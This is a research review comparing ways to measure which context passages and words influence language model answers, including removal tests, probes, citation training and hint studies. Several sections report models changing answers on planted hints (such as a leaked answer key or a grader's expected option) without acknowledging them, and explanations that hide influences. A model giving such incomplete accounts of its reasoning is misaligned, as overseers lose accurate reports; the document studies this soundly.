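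| Deleted passage | Measured sensitivity | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average error | | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |

Predictor A finds the most important passage, but its values are 0.6 too high, as a handful of removal tests on the new task would show. Predictor B's values have the right average and a much smaller error, so anyone who looked only at average error would choose B, even though it picks the least important passage as the most important.

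Kamiński and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should abstain, and found that it became badly calibrated on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. They converted the probe's scores to probabilities and had the model abstain when the probability of missing information was at least 0.5. Half the questions in each dataset were unanswerable. The two models they examined most closely abstained on 94–99% of the maths questions and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The scores still ranked questions within individual datasets better than chance in seven of eight cases.

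No single threshold can work well when the scores for one dataset are nearly all above those for another. With the best single threshold, Qwen3.5-9B handled 60.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% when a one-line prompt told it to abstain if necessary. Choosing a threshold for each dataset would help but requires some labels from the new task.

Kazei's margins don't distinguish the two kinds of failure, because they depend on the probe's threshold for labelling an answer correct. In one of Gemma's failures on PopQA, the probe's accuracy was 38.3%, while always predicting the more common outcome, almost certainly an incorrect answer, would have scored 80.2%. A probe that ranked answers perfectly would score 38.3% if its scores were so high that it labelled every correct answer and 77% of the incorrect ones as correct. A probe that labelled 69% of answers as correct at random would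 score the same. The AUC on PopQA would show which of these the actual probe is closer to.

### Comparing with a classifier that sees only the wording

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a probe's success on a new dataset comes from the wording. The method trains a classifier on the text alone, using the same source dataset as the probe, and tests it unchanged on the same target dataset. Garg calls the classifier's score the *transfer floor*. Computing it requires only the published questions and labels, not the language model.

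In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published probes to show that language models represent whether a statement is true. Two of their datasets contain statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. Within these datasets, a classifier using short strings of letters and words reaches 0.99 and 0.97 accuracy, so a probe's high score there is little evidence that the model represents truth.

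The results are very different on statements about Spanish–English translations. After training on both number datasets, the text classifier gets 0.49 on the translations, which is chance. The probes reach 0.97 on two Llama models. Garg expresses the advantage as a share of the possible improvement:

share = (probe − floor) / (best possible score − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

A second test transfers the probes from statements about cities to negated statements about translations. The probes score 0.96 and 0.99, compared with a floor of 0.50 set by a text classifier. These comparisons are good evidence that the probes detect something beyond the wording, though a stronger text classifier could raise the floor. They don't show that the models use the information when they answer.

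In other transfers, a cue can reverse. A classifier trained only on the "larger" statements scores 0.00 on the "smaller" ones. If it has learned which pairs of numbers make "x is larger than y" true, it will call "x is smaller than y" true for the same pairs and be wrong every time. The probe scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model's probe apparently relied on much the same cue. When the floor is far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores with chance instead of calculating a share, because a probe could beat such a floor and still be useless.

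Training on both kinds of comparison makes it harder to rely on a cue that holds for only one, and the same should apply to removal predictors. If passages that share many words with the question usually contain the answer in the training data, a predictor may learn to rate such passages highly everywhere. It will then do badly when the closest match is an outdated version of the right page. Adding datasets with misleading matches to the training data would discourage this.

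### Why a removal predictor might fail on a new task

Average sensitivity differs so much between datasets that a predictor could be far off on a new dataset if it relies on the average from its training data. In Knot's test data, the average is 0.71 for SQuAD and 0.40 for the other four datasets combined, so a predictor that had learned only the average of those four would be 0.31 too low on SQuAD. If MedQA were left out instead, the predictor would be 0.32 too high on MedQA. These errors affect calibration, and a few removal tests on the new dataset could correct most of them.

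Differences in what the model already knows are harder to correct, because they vary from question to question. For example, a predictor trained on questions about Wikipedia articles may underestimate the effect of deleting passages from a company's internal manual, which the model has never seen. The predictor might also rank passages wrongly in a mixture of public and private documents. A predictor that uses hidden states could in principle detect what the model knows, but Kazei's results suggest that this signal transfers better in some models than in others.

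Knot may also make errors on longer inputs, because most of its training questions have only nine to twelve units and its noisy-OR formula adds up even tiny contributions. If each unit covers a factor by 0.05, deleting twelve gives a coverage of 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, but deleting a hundred gives 0.99. Knot could therefore predict that removing a hundred irrelevant sentences would almost certainly change the answer, unless it had learned to assign them coverage much closer to zero.

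A predictor can score lower on a new task without having become worse, because the new inputs may contain less information about what it predicts. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity the calculation required. When the simulated data changed, the probe's R², the proportion of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data also contained less information about that quantity, so the best possible R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82. Similarly, no text-only predictor can be accurate on questions where the effect of a deletion depends mainly on what the model remembers.

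### A test for removal predictors

The following test would show whether a removal predictor has learned something that applies beyond its training datasets:

1. Train it on all the datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set. To test a new kind of task, leave out every dataset of that kind together. For Knot, this would mean leaving out both SQuAD and HotpotQA, the two that come with their own passages.
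2. Choose the layer and all other settings without using the test dataset. Otherwise the result may be too favourable.
3. Report the average error and the rank correlation separately for each test dataset. Report the ranking within each question too, because users want to know which passage matters for a particular answer.
4. Compare these results with simple baselines trained on the same datasets.
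5. Correct the predictor's values using a small number of removal tests from the new dataset, such as 20, and report the error on the rest before and after.
6. Repeat everything with several language models.

These tests need at least three baselines. The first predicts the average sensitivity of the training datasets or, in a more demanding version, the true average of the test dataset. The second uses only the wording, including word overlap between the question and the passages. The third uses only the number and type of deleted units. Tong and colleagues' regression on size alone reached a rank correlation of 0.445 on the familiar datasets, compared with 0.699 for Knot, so a moderate correlation on a new dataset could come from the number of units deleted.

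The first five steps would take little compute for Knot. Tong and colleagues already have removal results for all five datasets, so they would only need to retrain a small network for each dataset or group left out. Repeating the test on another language model takes more compute, because the removal results have to come from that model. Each of the 5,084 questions needs one run for the original answer and up to twelve for the deletions, which makes at most about 66,000 runs in total.

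Step 6 can mean either retraining the predictor for each model, which shows whether the method works generally, or applying a trained predictor to a new model. Of the three main predictors, only Knot allows the second. But Knot makes the same prediction for every model, so if deleting a passage has an effect of 1 on one model and 0 on another, its average error across the two must be 0.5. Measuring how often models differ in this way would show how accurate any predictor of this kind could be.

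A general-purpose language model could serve as another baseline. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) includes a prompt that gives Claude Opus 4.6 a problem divided into segments, another model's complete response and that model's name. Claude scores each segment from 0 to 1 by how likely its removal is to change the answer. Unlike Knot, it receives the response and could take into account what the named model is likely to have learned in training. If Claude ranked passages on a new dataset as well as a trained predictor did, the main reason to still collect thousands of removal results for training would be that a small predictor costs much less to run.

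## What models say about their evidence, compared with removal

A user can also ask the model what its answer was based on, which takes one more question and no removal tests. This self-report can leave out something that influenced the answer (an *omission*) or name something the model did not use (a *false claim of use*).

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

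Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether models' explanations match their behaviour. If a model lists the words it needs to classify a film review, they black out those words and ask again in a new conversation. The model should then be unable to classify the review. They also asked models to do the blacking out themselves, or to edit a text so that the answer would change. For Llama 2 70B, the word lists passed on only two of the four tasks, and the edits only on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues note that a failure is less informative than a pass because it may come from the wording of the request. A model could also pass by blacking out the whole review, although they did not see this happen.

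In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hints that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the experiment to a dozen models.

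### Hints in twelve reasoning models

All twelve models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and the newest date from late 2025 or early 2026. Young used 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each of six hints, all favouring the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This is a removal test in which the hint is the unit removed, except that the run without the hint comes first.

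Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the main method, Claude Sonnet 4 read the chain of thought and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Influential cases | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
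|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects the option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

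With Claude as judge, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active at a time explained only 7% of this variation.

The professor hint shows how much the result depends on the definition. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude looked for signs that the answer rested on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought that mentions the professor, works through the problem and happens to reach the professor's answer would pass the first test. It could fail the second because it doesn't say that the hint influenced the answer. Young did not check either method against human labels, so Claude's mistakes may also explain some of the gap.

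Some switches may be unrelated to the hint, because any change to a prompt can change the course of a long chain of thought. The sixth hint, which adds no text and only moves the wrong option to first place, can be used to estimate roughly how often this happens. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3.1%). With the hint about an earlier choice, they switched in 650 runs (10.9%). If 186 of those switches were accidental, and the model correctly did not credit the hint in any of them, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The correction is much smaller for the other hints.

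DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints are more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. Rates from different hint studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt told them to select one option, and an answer that gives only that option can't mention the hint. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint.

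Every hint in these experiments was wrong, but most documents people give a model are meant to help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds for documents, tests with misleading text will overstate how often models mention the evidence they used.

### Deleting one word and asking the model about it

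In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary words instead of planted sentences. They used Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Their first test concerns the chain of thought. At each word the model wrote, they delete one earlier word of the chain, keep everything else, and check which next word is now most probable. If the most probable word changes, the deleted word is a *pivot word*. They then show the same model the problem and the chain, with the pivot word marked, and ask whether deleting that word would change the next one. On 100 questions per dataset, the Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for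 10.7% to 46.4%.

The second test deletes each word of the prompt in turn and measures the effect on the whole response, including the chain of thought:

influence of word k = | L(prompt) − L(prompt without word k) |

Here L is the average log-probability per token of the model's original response. This time the experimenters asked whether the response depends on each word with an influence of at least 0.1. The models answered "no" for 9.1% to 68.0% of these words.

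Jiang and colleagues conclude that models largely cannot identify which words steer their reasoning. The measured effects seem real. Pivot words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention in the model they examined. In the second test, blanking out a word's internal record while leaving the other words in place usually identified the same word as deletion did. It is less clear that "no" was the wrong answer to the questions the models received.

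### Influence or relevance

In the paper's main example, Qwen-3.5-4B has just written "While they are not a". Its most probable next word is "complete", at 14.4%, followed by "significant", at 12.1%. The model said that an "and" 17 words earlier didn't matter, but deleting it lowers "complete" to 8.5% and leaves "significant" unchanged, which makes "significant" the most probable next word.

That is a mistake if the model always writes the most probable word, as it does in this experiment. But this rule wasn't in the question, and a model that sampled words according to their probabilities would write something other than "complete" more than 85% of the time, with or without the "and". Counting only deletions that shift the probabilities by some minimum amount would show how much of the result comes from near-ties.

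The rates also cover only words whose deletion had an effect. A model that answered "yes" for 90% of all words, influential or not, would have a denial rate of 10%, even though its answers didn't distinguish influential words from the rest. A model that answered "yes" for 50% of the influential words and 5% of the others would have a denial rate of 50%, but its answers would be far more informative. The Gemma models' lower rates could therefore reflect more accurate self-reports or just a greater tendency to answer "yes". Asking the same question about words whose deletion changes nothing would distinguish these explanations.

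Three co-authors rated 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had dismissed and mostly agreed with the model, judging 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning step. Each word got only one rating, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The raters were also answering a different question from the experiment, since a word can be superfluous to an argument and still affect which of two synonyms comes next. Their ratings suggest that the model was judging *relevance*, whether the reasoning needs the word, while the experimenters were measuring *influence*, whether the word changes the output. If so, about 20 of the 150 denials were wrong about relevance and the rest were right.

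Other models' verdicts support the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered the same questions about words from the maths problems. Their agreement with the original model was between 0.55 and 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was slightly higher, at 0.68 to 0.72. An outside model has only the text to go by. If the original model had special access to its own processing, one would expect its verdicts to differ from the outside models' and to predict the measured effects better. The agreement scores don't directly test how well the verdicts predict those effects, but they are consistent with the original model reading its own output much as an outside model would.

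In the second test, the wording of the question nearly guarantees that the model judges relevance. Jiang and colleagues ask whether the response uses the word's "value, quantity, or specific meaning" to reach its claim or numbers, and tell the model that words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. They acknowledge that this favours "no" for function words and that they did not try a neutral version. The measure of influence, by contrast, responds to any change in the likelihood of the exact wording. A score of 0.1 means that the probability of a typical token changed by about 10%, which can happen even if the reasoning and the answer stay the same.

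If the denials were mostly about small changes in wording, they should become rarer as influence grows. The table shows how many influential words each model dismissed, totaled from the printed results for the three datasets.

| Model | Influence at least 0.1 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 334 of 699 (48%) | 100 of 265 (38%) | 32 of 104 (31%) | 6 of 25 |
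| Qwen-3.5-9B | 78 of 232 (34%) | 42 of 113 (37%) | 31 of 80 (39%) | 19 of 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 124 of 447 (28%) | 11 of 94 (12%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 1 of 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91 of 620 (15%) | 18 of 203 (9%) | 1 of 83 (1%) | 0 of 28 |

What the models say about their evidence agrees with the removal results for three of the four models. The Gemma models dismissed only 3 of the 116 words with an influence of at least 0.3. The exception is Qwen-3.5-9B, and nearly all of the influential words it dismissed came from the maths problems. Some of these words may belong to the instructions, since "concise" and "answer" were common among them. An instruction to be concise can affect almost every sentence of a response without supplying any of the facts in it.

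Still, some of the denied words did affect the answer. To improve reasoning, Jiang and colleagues blanked out the model's internal record of the most influential denied word in the prompt and generated the response again. For Qwen-3.5-4B on the maths problems, this changed the final answer in 23.0% of the questions where it was done. It corrected 13.5% of the answers and made 4.6% wrong, and overall accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2%. The other three models gained between 1.1 and 1.5 points on average over five benchmarks.

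So a word that the model called filler could change the result of a calculation, at least when the experimenters blanked it out. The verdicts were still informative. When the experimenters blanked out the most influential word regardless of the verdict, accuracy fell to 44.2%, presumably because that word was often a number the calculation needed. The model could often tell which words a solution needed, but it was poor at judging which other words would lead it to a wrong answer.

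### One answer, ten documents

A citation is a more practical kind of self-report because it names a whole document or sentence that the user can check. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compared citations with removal tests for the question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters received ten documents, answered correctly that both men were American, and cited exactly the two documents that HotpotQA's creators had marked as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then deleted the documents one at a time and generated a new answer each time.

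| | Above the influence threshold | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

By this count, one of the answer's two citations was to a document with little influence, and the answer did not cite seven documents that had more influence. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have strengthened the impression that these two were American too.

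The measure makes that interpretation doubtful. It doesn't use probabilities but compares the new text with the old:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. The threshold is normally the median score of the ten documents, so about half of them count as influential, or more if there are ties. The average score in this case was 0.97. If that is the average of all ten, the lowest possible score for any one document is about 0.65, because none of the others can exceed 1. Removing the cited document with "weak" influence therefore still changed most of the measured output, though less than removing the others did.

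Removing almost any document, even one about an unrelated filmmaker, changed nearly everything. The small model's output may have been unstable, or the comparison may have picked up differences in phrasing. Replacing a document with a different irrelevant one would help distinguish these effects from real influence.

This is also a single example. Faizan and Alharthi ran the rest of their system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal tests to save computation, so they have no estimate of how common the pattern is. The large run does show a different mismatch between citations and answers, since the model scored 71.55% for citing the right documents but answered only 53.53% of the questions correctly.

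### Training citations with removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal tests to improve citations instead of only checking them. Their model writes a statement and then cites sentences from the context by number. Let r be the statement, C the context and E the cited sentences. Two quantities measure how good the citation is:

drop = log p(r given C) − log p(r given C without E)

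hold = log p(r given E alone) − log p(r given C)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited sentences, and a high hold means that they are enough by themselves. These are close to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the sign of the second reversed. When they are added, the first term cancels:

reward = log p(r given E alone) − log p(r given C without E)

In the method's first stage, the model proposes ten citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. In the second, training on about 2,000 documents with questions teaches the model to prefer these better citations to the original ones in each response. The model can then cite without running any removal tests, and its citations serve as predictions of which parts of the context each statement depends on.

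The starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama already trained to cite. The test was LongBench-Cite, which covers five kinds of long-document tasks. GPT-4o checks whether the cited sentences fully support each statement and whether each one is relevant, and the two results are combined into an F1 score.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs per response | 68.9 |
| Starting model | 73.8 |
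| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After training | 77.9 |
| After training, best of ten citations | 79.1 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 |

Training hardly affected the answers, whose correctness score rose from 69.6 to 69.8. Both parts of the reward, drop and hold, contributed. On HotpotQA, choosing the best of ten candidates by drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Choosing by hold alone raised it to 67.0, and choosing by the sum of the two raised it to 68.8.

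The winning citations used in training tend to be slightly longer, so the model can learn to give longer citations instead of better ones. Chuang and colleagues padded the losing citations with nearby sentences to remove the difference in length. Without the padding, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5, lower than before training, compared with 71.5 with it.

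These scores measure whether a cited sentence supports the statement, not whether it influenced the statement. GPT-4o isn't given any information about influence, so it would give a post-rationalized citation full marks if the sentence supported the statement. Picking the best of ten raises the removal-based reward by construction, but the benchmark doesn't show how much of this carries over to a trained model that cites without the selection step. The gain of 5.3 points matters to someone who only wants to verify a claim, but it is at best indirect evidence about where the claim came from.

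The reward also has the same weaknesses as removal tests. Suppose a model doesn't know the capital of Germany, and two passages both name Berlin. The probability of "Berlin" is 0.9 with at least one passage and 0.01 with neither. Citing one passage gives a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, because the other passage still supplies the answer. Citing both gives log 0.9 − log 0.01 = 4.5. The reward therefore favours citing every copy, which is useful for finding evidence, although a reader needs only one.

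If the model already knows the capital, the probability stays near 0.98 whatever the context contains. Every citation, including one of the night-life passage, then gets a reward of about 0, and the model learns almost nothing from it. Citations for well-known facts may therefore improve less than average.

### How one model decides to cite

Removal tests treat the model as a black box. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what triggers a citation. They gave it simple questions, each with one document that was either relevant or irrelevant. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." An irrelevant document has the same form but states a fact about something else. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it took the information from there.

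Right after the answer, the model either opens a bracket for a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The experimenters measured the difference between its scores for these two tokens. They then used *activation patching*, which copies some of the internal activations from one run into another. If activations from the run with the relevant document make the model more inclined to cite in the other run, those activations help to cause the citation. The measure is

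recovered share = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

where d is the difference in scores. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means that it has no effect.

No single component controls the decision. The earliest layers first mark "Uganda" in the document, and the model connects it to the same word in the question. Patching the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then add to the effect. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring any one head in a run with an irrelevant document recovered only about 10–30%. The signals combine at the end of the answer.

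Amplifying these components by a fifth produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, where the model receives several documents, adjusting the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names between question and document. They expected a faithful citation to depend on the model's internal representation of the answer, but the activations at the answer token were not among the most decisive. A citation could then come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain why pasting a few words of an answer into an unrelated plot summary could attract the citation, as Khan and Bhuyan found.

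However, the experiment made a name-matching rule easy to find, because the relevant document always named the subject of the question and the irrelevant one was about something else. A document that says "Uganda exports coffee" would be a harder test, because it matches the name but doesn't contain the answer. Whether the model cited it for "Kampala" would show whether it relies on the name alone or also checks what the document says about Uganda.

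More importantly, van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they cannot say whether that process shares components with the decision to cite. Both might start by matching names, in which case the citation would be more faithful than they suggest. Their results also come from one model, and the patching results come only from questions with a single sentence pattern.

### What it takes to show an omission or a false claim

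Removing a passage can provide stronger evidence that a model failed to cite something it used than that it cited something it didn't use. If deleting an uncited passage changes the answer, and the change isn't a side effect of the deletion, then the answer depended on a passage the model didn't cite. But a citation may be accurate even if deleting the cited passage changes nothing, because a model can use a passage and still be able to give the same answer without it.

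| Design | Omission | False claim of use |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Yes, when a hint changes the answer and the model doesn't acknowledge it | No, because only influential hints enter the rate |
| Acting on the explanation (Madsen and colleagues) | Partly: if the model can still answer, the words left in the text were enough, though the explanation implied otherwise | Yes, for the claim that the listed words were necessary |
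| Deleting single words | Yes, as a denial, if the model understood the question as one about influence | No, because only influential words enter the rate |
| Citations against removal (ProvenAI) | Yes in principle, with a better measure of influence | Only as a suspicion |
| SelfCite | Not measured, because the score is for support | Not measured, for the same reason |
| Activation patching | Shows what prevents a citation, but not whether the model used the document | Shows how one could arise, but not whether it did |

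The hint experiments could test for false claims of relying on the hint with little extra work. Young has about 25,000 runs in which the model did not switch to the hinted option. In some of these, the model must have chosen the hinted option both with and without the hint. If the explanation in such a run attributes the answer to the professor's opinion, that claim is at least doubtful, though the opinion may have added to existing reasons for the answer.

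Editing a cited passage gives clearer evidence than removing it. Suppose passage 1 is edited to say "The capital of Germany is Munich", and the model answers "Berlin" and cites passage 1. The model cannot have copied its answer from passage 1, so the citation is a false claim of use. The same edit can reveal an omission if the answer changes to "Munich" and the model cites only passage 2. Editing equal numbers of cited and uncited passages would give a rate for each kind of error from the same set of answers.

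## Checking explanations by predicting behaviour

Hint and removal studies test whether a self-report identifies the right influences. We can also judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, an observer would expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

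### Predicting the answer to a related question

The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the observer, sees the question, the answer and a related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

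The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. In these, the related question describes another real record that differs in at most two features, which avoids medically impossible patients. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Five observer models made the predictions, and the table averages their results for some of the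 tested models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

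Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the first model kept its answer, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, this fell to 12–20%. The two strongest observers gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

Any sensible explanation of the answer might have this effect, even one written by another model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and for the GPT-5 family it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Another model's explanation therefore provides most of the benefit, and the model's own adds a little more.

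Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That would conflict with Jiang and colleagues' word-deletion experiments, where models seemed to judge their own text much as outsiders did. But a model could have this advantage without any access to how it reached a particular answer. If it has learned to treat cholesterol as the main sign of heart disease, it will tend to use cholesterol in its diagnoses and to mention it when asked to explain one. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than another model's explanation would, even if it worked out the explanation afterwards.

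### Helpful explanations that leave something out

Explanations can improve an observer's predictions on average even when they have the omissions that hint studies find. Suppose a model's diagnoses depend on chest pain and age, but its explanations mention only chest pain. The invented figures below show how well an observer might predict the model's diagnoses for 100 related patients.

| How the related patient differs | Patients | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
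|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 70 | 50 | 68 |
| Age | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 33%, close to the best real scores. Yet the explanations hide an influence and make the observer worse at predicting what happens when age changes. The score depends on how often the related questions vary the omitted feature. A hint study varies almost nothing except that feature, so it mostly tests the cases where an omission most harms the observer's predictions.

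The real data contain similar failures. In one dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight on and explained that it would avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

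Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6–15% of cases. The name is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right beforehand. The average gain was lowest on Moral Machines, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data. Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased the observers' errors on Moral Machines by about 30%.

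Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer. The highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gain was about 35% for both.

The test could also cover supplied context, although these datasets contain no passages. In the Berlin example, the related question would come with a passage edited to name Munich as the capital. A reader would predict the answer "Munich" from the explanation "passage 1 states it", and "Berlin" from "this is well known". Running the model with the edited passage would show which prediction was right.

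### Highlights when the source is known

Some explanations consist of highlighted words instead of sentences. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested whether highlights show which text a model used. They designed the inputs so that each candidate source supports a different answer, which means the answer shows which source the model used. In one example, about the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, the model's answer from memory is "Newport".

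| Setting | Supplied context | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that places the club in Ankara | Newport (memory) or Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A passage that places a wrestling company in Santiago | Newport (memory) or Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | One passage that places the club in Ankara and one that places it in Calgary | Ankara or Calgary |
| Mixed | The Santiago passage and the Ankara passage | Santiago or Ankara |

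The study used four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including two Qwen2.5 models. It compared four ways of scoring each token:

- *Feature ablation* replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how much the score of the answer falls. It is a removal test on single tokens.
- *Integrated gradients* adds up how strongly the answer's score responds to each token as the input changes gradually from blanks to the real text.
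- *Attention* uses the weights of one influential head in the last layer.
- *MechLight*, the study's own method, finds the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer, then uses that head's attention weights.

MechLight did best overall. With two conflicting or mixed passages, its five highest scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. With a single conflicting passage, feature ablation distinguished context from memory slightly better, removing 19.8% of the uncertainty compared with MechLight's 16.5%, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. Integrated gradients and attention removed about 9% of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because both methods had scored well on the usual faithfulness measures.

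Even with the best of these figures, about three quarters of the uncertainty remains. All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two long passages, they also tended to favour one position regardless of content. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one.

MechLight also uses information that a user would lack, which may account for some of its lead. It chooses a head using both the model's answer and the rival answer. In these experiments, those two answers identify the source, which is what the highlights are supposed to reveal. For an ordinary question, nobody supplies a rival answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, Sun (2026) acknowledges that the method suits cases with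 explicit candidates and that attention weights don't guarantee a causal effect.

The thesis also examines 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model copied its answer from the passage but none of the five most highlighted tokens was the answer. The highlights often fell on punctuation or words such as "The" in short passages, and on a name or description next to the answer in longer ones. Some fell on the question.

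Unlike removal tests, the design provides independent evidence of the source. But it works only when the sources disagree, a limitation it shares with the contradictions that Tighidet and colleagues used to train their probes.

### Omitted influences and false ones

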